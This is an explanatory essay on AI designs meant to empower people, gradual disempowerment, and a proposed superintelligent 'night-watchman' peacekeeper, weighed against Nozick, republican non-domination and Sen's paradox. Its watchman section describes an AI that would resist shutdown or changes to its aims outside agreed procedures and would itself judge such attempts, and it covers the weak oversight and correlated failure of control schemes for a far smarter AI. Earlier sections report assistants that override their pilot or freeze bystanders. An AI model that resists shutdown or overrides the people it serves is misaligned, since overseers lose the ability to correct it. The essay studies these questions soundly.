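Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. An assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. With four blocks around the person, an assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded in all 100 trials, and the person needed 4.8 steps on average. A second assistant tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. When it had two candidate goals and one was correct, it also always succeeded, in 2.57 steps on average. When the true goal was missing from its list, its success rate fell to 55%. It sometimes pushed a block onto the goal, and the person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further information about the goal.

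The researchers then asked 20 volunteers to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot program that wasn't given the landing site. For speed, the program used a rough substitute for empowerment, the spread of positions the craft could reach in ten random continuations. Volunteers landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the substitute. They also rated their control higher with the first copilot, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of survey questions.

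When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. They attribute this to an excessive emphasis on stability. But hovering also keeps every landing site available, while landing gives up all but one.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) found a way to estimate empowerment in more complicated settings, including the cooking game Overcooked. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant and its partner scored 91, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used Du and colleagues' method. The partner was a program that imitated human players, not a real person.

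They also proved that, under certain assumptions, raising a person's empowerment over a long enough period raises a lower bound on how well she does on average. One assumption is that her goals are spread evenly over every possible state of the world. Real goals aren't spread this way. Hardly anyone wants the kitchen on fire, for example, so an assistant that makes a fire easier to start doesn't help most cooks.

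In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write only what the programmer would predictably write next, and then stop. Suppose a suggestion must have at least a 50% chance of being entirely right, and a model gives the next three words probabilities of 90%, 80% and 20%. The chance of getting the first two right is 72%, but for all three it is about 14%, so the assistant would learn to suggest two words and leave the third to the programmer.

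In a double-blind study, 18 programmers tried this assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions, and 78% said they would rather use the trained one. The trained assistant protected their choices mostly by making fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333 from the untrained one. The programmers accepted a larger share of its suggestions, 8.1% compared with 6.2%, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

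A person must take some actions herself, even when they are predictable. Ellis and colleagues expect that future agents could take actions automatically when the human would predictably have taken them. If someone has voted for the same party for forty years, her next vote is very predictable, but an assistant that cast it for her would take away a decision that belongs to her.

### One person's choices against another's

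These assistants each served one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They generated 400 small grids with walls and boxes, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained each assistant either to maximise its user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less influence with the trained assistant than with one acting at random.

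| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered: maximising user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered: inferring user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had a reason to harm the bystander. Those that inferred the user's goal probably froze the bystander because they treated the bystander's movements as noise. A boundary rule would forbid freezing the bystander, but it would not help in another layout, where the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box and the assistant left the box there because moving it never benefited the user.

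Whether leaving the box in place counts as disempowerment depends on the baseline the researchers compare it with. The bystander is worse off than with an assistant that acts at random, which would sometimes free them by accident, but no worse off than with no assistant.

Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved fewer goals as a result. Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight, but acknowledge that the measurements don't determine the right weights.

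Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective for whole populations. Their measure is based on how likely a person is to achieve each of many possible goals:

Power = log₂ of the sum of (probability of achieving each goal)²

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, can achieve each outcome with probability ½, so she has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes the robot prefer to give people choices they can rely on.

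In a test on a small grid, a locked door separated a simulated person from a goal unknown to the robot. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power using a formula that protects those who have the least. In its simplest form, each person contributes −2^(−bits) to the total, so someone with 1 bit contributes −0.5 and someone with none contributes −1. Taking away Ann's last choice between two options lowers the total by 0.5. If Ben starts with 1 bit, giving him more power raises the total by less than 0.5, however much he gets, so the robot won't make that trade.

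The protection weakens as more people stand to benefit. If Ben and Cleo each go from 1 bit to 3, the gain is 2 × (0.5 − 0.125) = 0.75, so the robot would sacrifice Ann's last choice. Heitzig and Potham (2026) show in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that a formula with inequality aversion ξ rules out sacrificing one person's last choice for up to 2^ξ − 1 others who also start with 1 bit. The simplest form has ξ = 1. Protecting Ann against the combined gains of eight billion people would require ξ to be about 33, and the formula would then give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the least power. Nozick's side constraint protects her however many people would benefit, because it doesn't depend on their total gain.

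### Losing influence without an act of aggression

The critic's AI waited for people to become helpless, which suggests a plot. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence with no plot at all. Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, is one of the co-authors. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees that they will.
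2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose much of their influence over the systems.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Losses in one system spread to others, as when a company uses its profits to weaken regulation and then earns more.
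6. People could eventually be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to stay alive.

The third step relies on how much these systems now depend on people. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar where AI supplies the revenue. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse an order to shoot, but a government with automated forces would not depend on soldiers' obedience.

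The argument does not require a boundary violation. A company that buys software instead of hiring a clerk violates no one's boundaries, and neither does a customer who prefers its cheaper product. These transactions would pass Dalrymple's prediction-error test, however many there were.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well on investments or state payments but make few of the decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot afford land, energy or food. State payments would prevent poverty but also make people more dependent on the state just as the state came to need them less.

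Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that this kind of scenario leaves out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, although earlier technologies provoked organised opposition. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it is less reassuring about the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-equipped governments to become better at predicting and preventing unrest, so opposition would have to succeed while strikes and protests still had some effect.

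A second objection is that handing decisions to AI could be an improvement. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an Alignment Forum post, points out that human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent, and argues that refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI might be a grave mistake. It also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge.

A commenter defending the paper under *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* was unsure that giving each person a loyal AI representative would be enough. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it or find cleverer ways to threaten one another. The commenter considers it an open question whether such collective problems get easier when everyone becomes more intelligent together.

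*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that handing control to AI endangers humanity's future if people permanently lose the means to change the arrangement. People need a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to influence important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, but they don't have to supervise every action or understand every machine. By this standard, a city could let AI run its trains if it could still change the timetable, replace the operator or go back to human drivers.

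A legal right to go back to human drivers is little use if nobody can still drive a train. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) warns that measures of what people and AI achieve together miss slow changes in what people learn to do. It recommends distinguishing tools that widen people's options from tools that replace their decisions, and testing the effects on human skills before deployment. But one tool can do both. Satellite navigation, for example, lets a driver reach more places while she forgets how to find her way without it.

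Heitzig and Potham's basic objective has the same weakness, since an AI that expects to keep working reliably has little reason to preserve people's ability to manage without it. In their 2026 paper, they suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or against people's power.

A simple example shows how this could help. Suppose a person who depends on the AI has 10 bits of power while it works and none if it fails. If she keeps up some skills of her own, she has 8 bits while it works and 6 if it fails. The simplest form of the objective minimises the average of 2^(−bits). If the AI is certain to keep working, dependence scores about 0.001 and keeping her skills scores about 0.004, so the AI chooses dependence. If it assumes a 1% chance of failure, the scores are about 0.011 and 0.004, so it chooses to preserve her skills.

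That would address the withdrawal case better than a rule about promises does. But some people would rather not practise running a power station. If the AI pressed them to learn, or withheld help so that they had to, it would override their present decisions for the sake of their future ability to decide.

### Whether counting choices is more neutral than drawing lines

An AI can estimate empowerment without guessing what a person wants, but the measure isn't fully impartial. Like a boundary, it depends on a model, and somebody has to decide which outcomes the model distinguishes. A shopper who can choose any of 1,024 breakfast cereals has 10 bits of choice, while a believer who can either attend her church or stay away has 1 bit. An AI that valued every bit equally would close the church if doing so gave the shopper more than 1 extra bit of choice.

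Heitzig and Potham build this indifference into their measure as an axiom called "Neutrality". A person's power depends on how likely she is to achieve the goals in a given set, not on what those goals are. The axiom rules out favouritism only among goals already in the set, and somebody has to choose the set. If the designers list every cereal separately but count religion as a single pair of alternatives, they have already made choosing a cereal count for more than choosing a religion. They could give religion more weight, but they would then be making the value judgement that the measure was supposed to avoid.

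Designers of an AI meant to empower people must also decide whose choices count. Myers and colleagues note that reversing the sign of their objective would produce an AI that minimises someone's empowerment, which a politician could use against opponents. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties in deciding who counts as human in very large settings. Deciding whom to protect is similarly difficult with boundary rules, but they don't require calculating how many of one person's options are worth one of another's.

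How far ahead an AI looks matters most for people who make lasting commitments. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that having a child leaves a couple with fewer places to go on holiday, and that an AI should not discourage them for that reason. A woman who enters a convent for life gives up far more. Her vow may rule out few of her options over the next week, but over the next forty years it rules out most of the lives she could have led.

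A partial answer is that the opportunity to take a vow is itself an option, which an AI that prevented all vows would remove. Heitzig and Potham therefore predict that their robot would ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order but would eventually obey, since otherwise the person would never really have had the choice. Whether it would obey when the choice is a vow this large depends on how much weight its designers give to the distant future and to the goal of living as a nun.

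Effective empowerment, the version Myers, Yang and their colleagues use, is also biased against settled lives. It measures the information carried by a person's actual behaviour instead of the maximum she could achieve. If a nun goes to chapel at six every morning without fail, her choice at six carries no information, because an observer could already predict it. She scores 0 at that moment even if the convent door is open. A bored tourist who goes to a different café each morning scores higher. The original definition uses the maximum, so it would at least count the nun's option to leave.

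Boundary rules handle the nun's case better. Her vow crosses nobody's boundary, so an AI following them would leave her alone. But it would also leave alone a woman who stays in a convent because she has nowhere else to live. A measure of choice would detect that woman's lack of alternatives, although it could not show whether she would want any of them. Some philosophers hold that a nun's autonomy also depends on her relationships with the other nuns, which neither approach measures.

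A designer could combine the approaches by forbidding the AI to reduce people's power below its starting level, without asking it to increase that power. Heitzig and Potham (2026) mention such constraints but warn that they may be impossible to satisfy. This constraint would forbid the withdrawal and give the AI no reason to discourage a vow that people could already take. But if it applied to each person separately, it would preserve a dictator's power along with his subjects'. If it applied only to a combined total, the AI could take choices from one person and make up the loss by giving more to others.

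## Non-interference enforced by a superintelligent peacekeeper

An AI that stays outside everyone's boundaries does not stop armies, terrorists or other AI systems from crossing them. Some researchers therefore want a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human or institution, to enforce non-interference on everyone else, in a role modeled on Nozick's night-watchman state.

### How Nozick justified a monopoly of force

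According to *Minimal State*, an article on Libertarianism.org, Nozick thought a state must hold a monopoly on legitimate force in its territory, or something close to one, and must protect everyone there, including people who don't pay. Anarchists object to the monopoly. A woman who hires a private protection firm can switch to another if the firm is negligent, overcharges her or violates her rights itself, but she has no such recourse against a state. Nozick considered this a serious problem, according to Essential Scholars (2023), an educational site about free-market thinkers.

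Nozick answered by describing how a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. People without a government hire protection agencies, and one agency comes to dominate. It forbids outsiders to punish its clients by unreliable methods. Because the ban leaves outsiders less able to defend themselves, the agency owes them compensation, and it compensates them by protecting them too. It then has both features of a state, although nobody intended to create one.

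Governments would probably create a superintelligent enforcer by treaty instead. Most people living under it would never have hired it or had a rival to switch to, so its defenders need a different justification.

In August 2022 Dalrymple proposed a "night watchman Singleton", a single AI without rivals that would guarantee its citizens a baseline of security and do nothing more. Everyone could then have their own AI, because the watchman would keep these systems from going to war. The drawback was that a single failure of the watchman could be fatal. In February 2023 he added that perhaps the watchman should only defend boundaries, "including those of aggressors". *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* collects both remarks.

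A police officer who shoots a gunman to save a hostage protects the hostage's boundary by crossing the gunman's. Dalrymple's watchman would try to disarm the gunman without hurting him, which only an enforcer much stronger and faster than anyone it polices could do. Taking the gun would still cross the gunman's boundary if a person's boundaries include their possessions.

### Neyman's proposal

Neyman published *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* in July 2025, and learned of Dalrymple's idea only after writing the piece. In his scenario, the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, war is a real possibility, and AI takes over most important decisions over perhaps a year or two. He assumes researchers have largely worked out how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The two powers would sign a treaty centred on a single superintelligence,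 which they would build together and limit to keeping the peace.

Neyman's watchman would protect countries more than individuals. It would stop invasions, genocides and engineered plagues, but leave ordinary murders to national police. Nozick's state, by contrast, protects each citizen against theft and fraud. But the watchman would also do much that Nozick's state does not, since several of its duties concern acts that cross nobody's boundary.

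### What the watchman would have to decide

Stopping invasions seems to be the watchman's easiest duty. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would tell the Russian government that the attack was bound to fail. If Russia attacked anyway, the watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. But the watchman would need a list of borders to defend, and Neyman calls it sad but perhaps necessary for the treaty to exempt a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to get China's agreement.

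Taiwan has its own government and army and is surrounded by sea, so its boundary is easy to find. The exemption would leave that boundary unprotected because China is strong enough to refuse the treaty. A commenter asked what the watchman should do if China sent police to make arrests in Taiwan rather than sending soldiers. The date of the list also matters, because a country that had lost a province a year before the watchman started work would become the aggressor if it tried to take the province back.

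Someone who releases a deadly virus crosses millions of boundaries. To prevent the release, the peacekeeper has to act against a person who has not yet crossed any, so it must decide how much suspicion justifies acting. Suppose ten million people have access to the necessary equipment and ten of them are planning an attack. A test that identifies all ten and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others would also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so the peacekeeper would search a thousand innocent people for every terrorist it caught. A superintelligence might have a far better test, but someone would still have to decide what ratio is acceptable.

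The peacekeeper would also have to watch people. Neyman asks for "minimally intrusive surveillance" and thinks invasions would be easy to detect in advance and bioterrorism somewhat harder. A rule against crossing boundaries can't determine how much intrusion is minimal, because looking inside a closed laboratory is itself a crossing. One commenter pointed out that operators can erase an AI inspector's memory of everything except its report on weapons, which they can't do with a human inspector. Another replied that people have good reason to distrust any promise to search only for weapons, since a government that can search everywhere will be tempted to look for other things. Laboratories could agree to inspect one another, but this would not help if a weapon were cheap enough to make at home.

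The watchman would block or audit any project that might produce a rival superintelligence. Training an AI does not cross anyone's boundary, so this restriction rests on a forecast of what the new system might do. The watchman would also be judging its own competitors. Neyman would soften the restriction by having the watchman improve itself continually, so that it could safely allow others to build more capable systems. This concession resembles the compensation Nozick's agency owes to the people it restricts. The watchman might earn money in the world economy to pay for its upgrades. It would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims unless they followed procedures agreed in advance.

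The watchman would also stop premature claims to space. Neyman imagines that in 1700 England gave each of the other major powers a part of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way beyond the Earth. He thinks nobody today should honour such a treaty, because its signatories did not speak for later generations and did not know what they were giving away. If Singapore made a similar deal now and launched probes to settle its share, the watchman would turn them back. As far as anyone knows, nobody lives there, so the probes would cross no boundary. The watchman would therefore need a theory of who may take unowned things, and when.

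A commenter thought this duty unnecessary because countries would ignore an absurd claim. Other countries took almost no notice when Spain and Portugal divided the non-European world between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas. But they could ignore the treaty because Spain and Portugal lacked the ships to enforce it. It would be harder to ignore a country whose self-copying probes had already occupied a thousand star systems.

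Preventing lock-in means preventing arrangements that nobody could later undo, such as a dictatorship that AI systems keep in power forever. A dictator who stays within his own borders doesn't violate any other country's. To stop him, the watchman would have to judge which governments had become permanent and then interfere inside a state, although its main job is to protect states from invasion. Authoritarian governments seem unlikely to sign a treaty that gives the watchman a strong form of this duty.

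The last duty is to prevent underhand negotiation. In Neyman's example, the United States tells Muslim countries that it will draw a lot of pictures of Muhammad unless they sign a deal. Drawing the pictures at home crosses no boundary, and American law permits it. The threat seems wrong because the Americans' only reason to make the drawings would be that the other side would hate them. To distinguish this from ordinary hard bargaining, such as refusing to sell grain below a certain price, the watchman has to know what each side wants and what it would have done anyway, but boundaries were supposed to make knowledge of preferences unnecessary. A commenter added that most negotiation uses some leverage and that few countries would give it up.

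Neyman expects disputes about all these duties. He suggests settling them with a court-like panel, or instructing the watchman to predict what some panel of people would agree on. Another option is for the watchman to follow a fair bargain between the world powers "in proportion to how much power they have", although he thinks this needs to be specified better. Each option would produce answers, but someone has to choose the panel, and a bargain weighted by power would again favour China over Taiwan.

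### Why the great powers might agree

Neyman expects broad support because every major power would prefer almost any version of the watchman to a war or an uncontrolled race. The powers would first agree on a written description of its duties. Inspectors would then verify that its builders had trained it on that description and had not hidden a back door in it. AI systems could help negotiators find terms acceptable to everyone.

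His precedent is the United States Constitution. The states disagreed about the slave trade and about how many representatives each should have, but they compromised because a union was worth more to them than winning either dispute. Such a compromise can harm people who have no say in it. Enslaved people had no delegates at the convention, and the Constitution prevented Congress from banning the importation of slaves before 1808. The Taiwan exemption would work the same way. To pass the test that agents with any values would accept the rule, a deal would need acceptance from everyone it affects, not just from every party strong enough to wreck it.

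He expects little lock-in because the watchman would have few powers. It would not allocate the universe or design a world government, although countries could form one voluntarily. Its charter should not name the United States or China, which may not matter in a hundred years.

The difficulty is keeping the peacekeeper's role limited, because it could become a government without anyone planning it. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a similar arrangement, a superintelligence that humans can override and whose limited mandate they must periodically renew. It describes three ways the mandate could grow. Legislatures that see the superintelligence perform well may give it more tasks, each by a proper vote. It may exceed its powers in a pandemic or a financial collapse, and a grateful public may approve afterwards. And the limits of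 a task such as "keeping the peace" are vague to begin with.

### When war is no longer the last resort

The first commenter on Neyman's proposal pointed out that a ban on war, besides saving lives, changes what each side gets if talks fail, and therefore what each can demand during them. On Earth, the fallback could be current property rights without war, but nobody has property rights in distant galaxies, so there is no equivalent fallback for them.

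An example shows why the choice matters. Suppose two countries are negotiating over an unclaimed resource worth 100. If they fought, the stronger would have a 70% chance of taking all of it, and each would lose 20 in the war. War is worth 70 − 20 = 50 to the stronger country and 30 − 20 = 10 to the weaker. An agreement saves 40, and if they share this equally, they end up with 50 + 20 = 70 and 10 + 20 = 30.

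| What happens if talks fail | Stronger country gets | Weaker country gets |
|---|---|---|
| They fight | 70 | 30 |
| Neither may use the resource | 50 | 50 |
| Whoever arrives first keeps it, and the stronger country would reach 90% of it first | 90 | 10 |

The stronger country would object if the watchman enforced the second fallback, and the weaker country would object if it enforced the third. A designer could avoid both objections by choosing a fallback that reproduces the expected result of a war without the destruction. That version might be the easiest to get countries to accept, but it would reward them for military strength that the watchman had made useless.

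The commenter allowed that the gains from peace might be large enough to persuade everyone to agree. But the powers would then have to settle some very difficult questions that Neyman had hoped to leave until after the peacekeeper was switched on. Blocking claims to space only partly postpones these questions, because while the ban lasts, it has the same effect as the second fallback in the table, which suits a country with no rockets better than one ready to launch.

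### A master who never interferes

Even if the watchman kept the peace for centuries without once exceeding its powers, republican philosophers would still say that it had made people less free. Republicanism here means a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, not the American party. Its central idea is non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's unchecked power to interfere, even if that power is never used.

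The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains the idea with the example of a slave whose master is kind and mostly leaves him alone. Republicans consider him unfree because the master may start whipping him at any time. They find it absurd to define freedom as only the absence of interference, since the slave would then have a good deal of it and would gain more as he learned to keep his master in a good mood.

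*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Philip Pettit, 2024) describes a person facing several open doors, with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. She can walk through whichever door she likes, but only because the doorkeeper lets her. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) restates this view of freedom in reply to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who had questioned how far it can support political conclusions.

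Applied to the watchman, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are free only if nobody has an unchecked power to interfere in their choices.
2. It makes no difference whether the holder of such a power uses it or wants to.
3. A power is checked only if the people subject to it can control how it is used.
4. An enforcer strong enough to stop every army could interfere in almost anyone's choices.
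5. People could not control an enforcer that much stronger than themselves.
6. People living under it would therefore be unfree, even if it never crossed a boundary.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, makes this argument about any friendly superintelligence. He says such a machine might treat people very well, but they would still be like pets with kind owners. He thinks researchers have concentrated on making AI benevolent because they think of freedom as being left alone.

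Some philosophers reject the second premise. They regard non-domination as an obscure name for secure non-interference, so a watchman that was certain never to misuse its power would leave people as free as before. Republicans reply that improving a master's character and reducing his power both make his slave safer, but only reducing his power makes the slave freer. Training an AI to be well disposed is like improving the master's character, so by this standard even complete success would not make people free under the watchman.

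Sparrow thinks an AI that never wanted to act against humanity would preserve freedom only if its design made such wants impossible. He doubts that anyone could build such an AI, and that it would still count as an agent. The second doubt is weak because, as Luck (2024) points out in *Freedom, AI and God*, most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents.

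Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but denies that this must be bad. Parents dominate young children, and few people would abolish that. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to wipe out every alien civilisation. An AI that could not act against human wishes would let this happen, so he prefers one that could and would intervene. He concludes that people should want only as much freedom as leaves someone able to stop them for the right reasons.

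This is a good reason to want some kind of enforcer, but it doesn't show that the enforcer has to be beyond control. Courts limit what parents may do, and parents' authority ends when their children grow up. Luck himself isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of master.

A defender of the watchman has a better reply within republicanism itself, which is that people are already dominated. Someone in a small country next to a nuclear power lives at its mercy, however well it behaves, and a watchman would end that. Republicans have long held that law creates freedom by protecting the weak from the strong, and that domination comes in degrees. A watchman could therefore reduce domination between countries while introducing a new kind over everybody. Whether people would gain on balance depends on how far anyone could control the watchman.

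### Amendment, divided powers and mutual oversight

Neyman would let the major powers amend the watchman's duties or retire it, but only by consensus. Pettit's "tough-luck test" for such arrangements is that people who dislike a decision should be able to regard it as bad luck under a system they control equally with everyone else, rather than as the work of a will hostile or indifferent to them. Nobody in Taiwan could regard the exemption that way, because each major power could veto any change and the Taiwanese would have no say.

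Designers could give every country or every person a vote, but if changing the peacekeeper requires everyone's agreement, a single power that benefits from it can keep it in place forever. Rost's arrangement is safer in this respect because the mandate lapses unless humans renew it. Ancient Rome similarly limited its emergency dictators to six-month terms.

Rost observes that the Roman dictatorship worked while dictators were only somewhat more capable than other Romans and had to go on living among them. Neither condition holds for a superintelligence. A right to override it would be worth little, because humans could exercise that right only if the superintelligence chose to obey. It would also have to judge whether an attempted shutdown had followed the agreed procedure, since one of its duties is to resist shutdowns that do not.

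Dividing the watchman's powers among several AIs would help with some failures. In one version Neyman suggests, one AI decides what to do, a second confirms that the action lies within the watchman's duties, and a third carries it out. If each has a 1% chance of going along with an abuse, and their errors are unrelated, all three will do so once in a million cases. But if the same company trained them on the same data, they may share a flaw, and the chance that all three go along could be close to 1%.

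Human overseers have a similar weakness. Rost compares the watchman to a central bank, which may be secretive but still have to answer to a legislature that can replace its governor. The checks on a central bank are separate, so one can fail while the others hold. When an institution is far more intelligent than its overseers, all the checks depend on people understanding what it is doing, so they tend to fail together.

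If neither power trusts a joint system, Neyman suggests that each could build its own. The Chinese watchman would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one would oversee the rest of the world. He acknowledges that the American watchman might intervene to stop an invasion of Taiwan while the Chinese one tried to stop that intervention. Rost thinks that any workable design would need several AIs to check one another. That might protect the two powers from each other's AIs, but a country like Brazil would be overseen by a foreign watchman, which might make a deal with the other one without consulting Brazil.

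A commenter instead proposed separate territories with free movement between them, so that people could choose their watchman. This restores the anarchist's remedy of switching to another protector. It would reduce domination for anyone able to move, if other territories had to admit them. But a lenient watchman might allow someone to build a weapon that threatened all the other territories, which is what a watchman was meant to prevent.

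None of these designs gives ordinary people control over an enforcer stronger and cleverer than they are, and Rost concludes that non-domination under these conditions needs new theory as well as better institutions. He also raises the objection that his standards come from democratic and republican thought, so a ruler that citizens can't understand may have been bound to fail them. He answers that the same standards gave mixed results for existing institutions. That is true, but the standards still aren't neutral, because someone who believes that a wise and benevolent God rightly rules the world may see nothing wrong with having the right kind of master.

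### Two readers and one book

An enforcer of personal boundaries would face a further problem even if everybody controlled it equally. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved that protecting even a very small personal sphere can conflict with giving people what they all prefer. His examples of personal matters include the colour of a person's walls and whether they sleep on their back or belly, which should be up to the individual even if most neighbours object.

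The other principle in the proof is the Pareto principle, which holds that if every individual prefers one state of affairs to another, the preferred state is better for society (Chang, 2000, *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*). Sen showed that if people may have any preferences at all, no method of ranking outcomes can always respect this principle and also let at least two people each settle one personal matter.

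His illustration has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of a pornographic book. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more, according to Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009).

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
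| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The contradiction takes three steps:

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business, and he prefers that nobody does. So nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it.
2. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business, and he prefers to read it. So Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it.
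3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. So Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it.

Each outcome is now worse than one of the others, so the ranking is circular. This happens because each man cares about what the other reads. If both cared only about their own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude would not, and neither would object.

Nozick replied, in a passage Mezzetti quotes, that rights "set the constraints within which a social choice is to be made" by removing some options, rather than by ranking outcomes. Once Prude decides not to read and Lewd decides to read, society has nothing left to rank. Dalrymple's plan of December 2022 has the same structure, since its boundary features exclude some plans before the stakeholders bargain over the rest.

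The reply removes the contradiction, but Lewd still ends up with the book even though both men would have preferred Prude to have it. They could fix this by agreeing that Lewd will give up the book and Prude will read it. Prude would be waiving his right not to read it, so the result depends on whether the enforcer recognises waivers.

### Whether people may give up their protection

If the enforcer ignores waivers, Prude's promise is worthless, so Lewd keeps the book and the enforcer has blocked an outcome they both want. The same policy would prevent a government from inviting in a friendly army to help against a militia. Nozick would have opposed this policy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, he rejected all paternalistic laws and would have objected even to one requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets.

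An enforcer that recognises waivers has to decide what to do when somebody changes his mind. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather put it down. The deal then holds only if an AI built to protect personal boundaries forces Prude to read a book he hates, or penalises him for refusing.

The enforcer would also have to check that each waiver was genuine. A government may invite foreign troops because it wants help, or because those troops are already massed at the border. To tell these cases apart, the enforcer would have to make the same judgements it must make to prevent extortion.

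Some waivers are permanent. Nozick thought a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. A republican would refuse to enforce that contract, even if the person signed it freely, because it gives him a master. A designer could compromise by letting people withdraw any waiver at any time. This would work for most surgery and for invited armies, but not for Lewd and Prude, because Prude would withdraw as soon as Lewd handed over the book.

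## Convergence: the argument that agents with any values would respect boundaries

Agents would need less enforcement if they had their own reasons to respect one another's boundaries. Critch thinks they do, whatever else they value. If he is right, boundary rules pass the second test of neutrality, and even an AI that cared nothing for people would have some reason to leave them alone.

### A protected place to walk away to

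Critch's earliest argument builds on his point that bargainers need a protected position to fall back on if they don't reach a deal, which boundaries can supply. Agents with different values can often gain by making deals with each other, so they would all have a reason to want boundaries respected.

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 a precise way for fallbacks to determine the deal. Bargainers should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. Suppose Rosa and Karl can grow 10 tonnes of grain if they work together, and each values every tonne equally. If Rosa could grow *r* tonnes alone and Karl could grow *k*, Nash's solution picks the share *x* for Rosa that maximises

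(x − r) × (10 − x − k)

The answer is x = (10 + r − k) / 2. If neither could grow anything alone, each gets 5 tonnes. If a well on Rosa's side of the fence would let her grow 4 tonnes alone, she gets 7 and Karl gets 3, and these shares are reversed if the well is on Karl's side. Both may want a fence, but moving it a few metres would give whoever gains the well 4 more tonnes.

The formula also shows why fallbacks need protecting. The shares depend only on the difference between the two fallbacks, so Rosa gains as much by lowering Karl's as by raising her own. Suppose she has the well and he has a stream that would let him grow 2 tonnes. They agree on 6 for her and 4 for him. If she can credibly threaten to dam the stream, his fallback drops to 0 and the shares become 7 and 3, so the threat alone gains her a tonne. Critch notes that Nash wrote in 1953 about the problem of fallbacks that depend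 on what happens in the talks. A rule that protected both farms would remove the threat.

It is less clear whether both farmers would accept that rule. If they are certain to reach a deal, they have 10 tonnes to divide with or without the rule, so any gain for one is a loss for the other. Rosa would lose a tonne by giving up her threat. If each could ruin the other's farm, they would split the grain evenly, and Karl would lose a tonne by accepting the rule. Both gain only if threats are wasteful. For example, if guarding against each other uses up 1.5 tonnes of each farmer's share, they end up with 3.5 tonnes each, and both would do better under the rule. Real conflicts usually are wasteful, so Critch's argument often works, but the reason is this waste rather than a need for fixed fallbacks in bargaining.

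Critch suggests three places to look for a protected fallback. A party may have a physically strong boundary. If not, a social convention may protect a weak one. If there is no convention either, the parties can ask what they would have agreed to before knowing which of them they would be. These can give different answers. For example, there may be a wall around the well because Rosa's grandfather seized it, while village custom gives everyone water, and people who didn't know which farm they would get might choose to share it equally. Critch considers the three in order, so a strong wall takes priority over custom and fairness.

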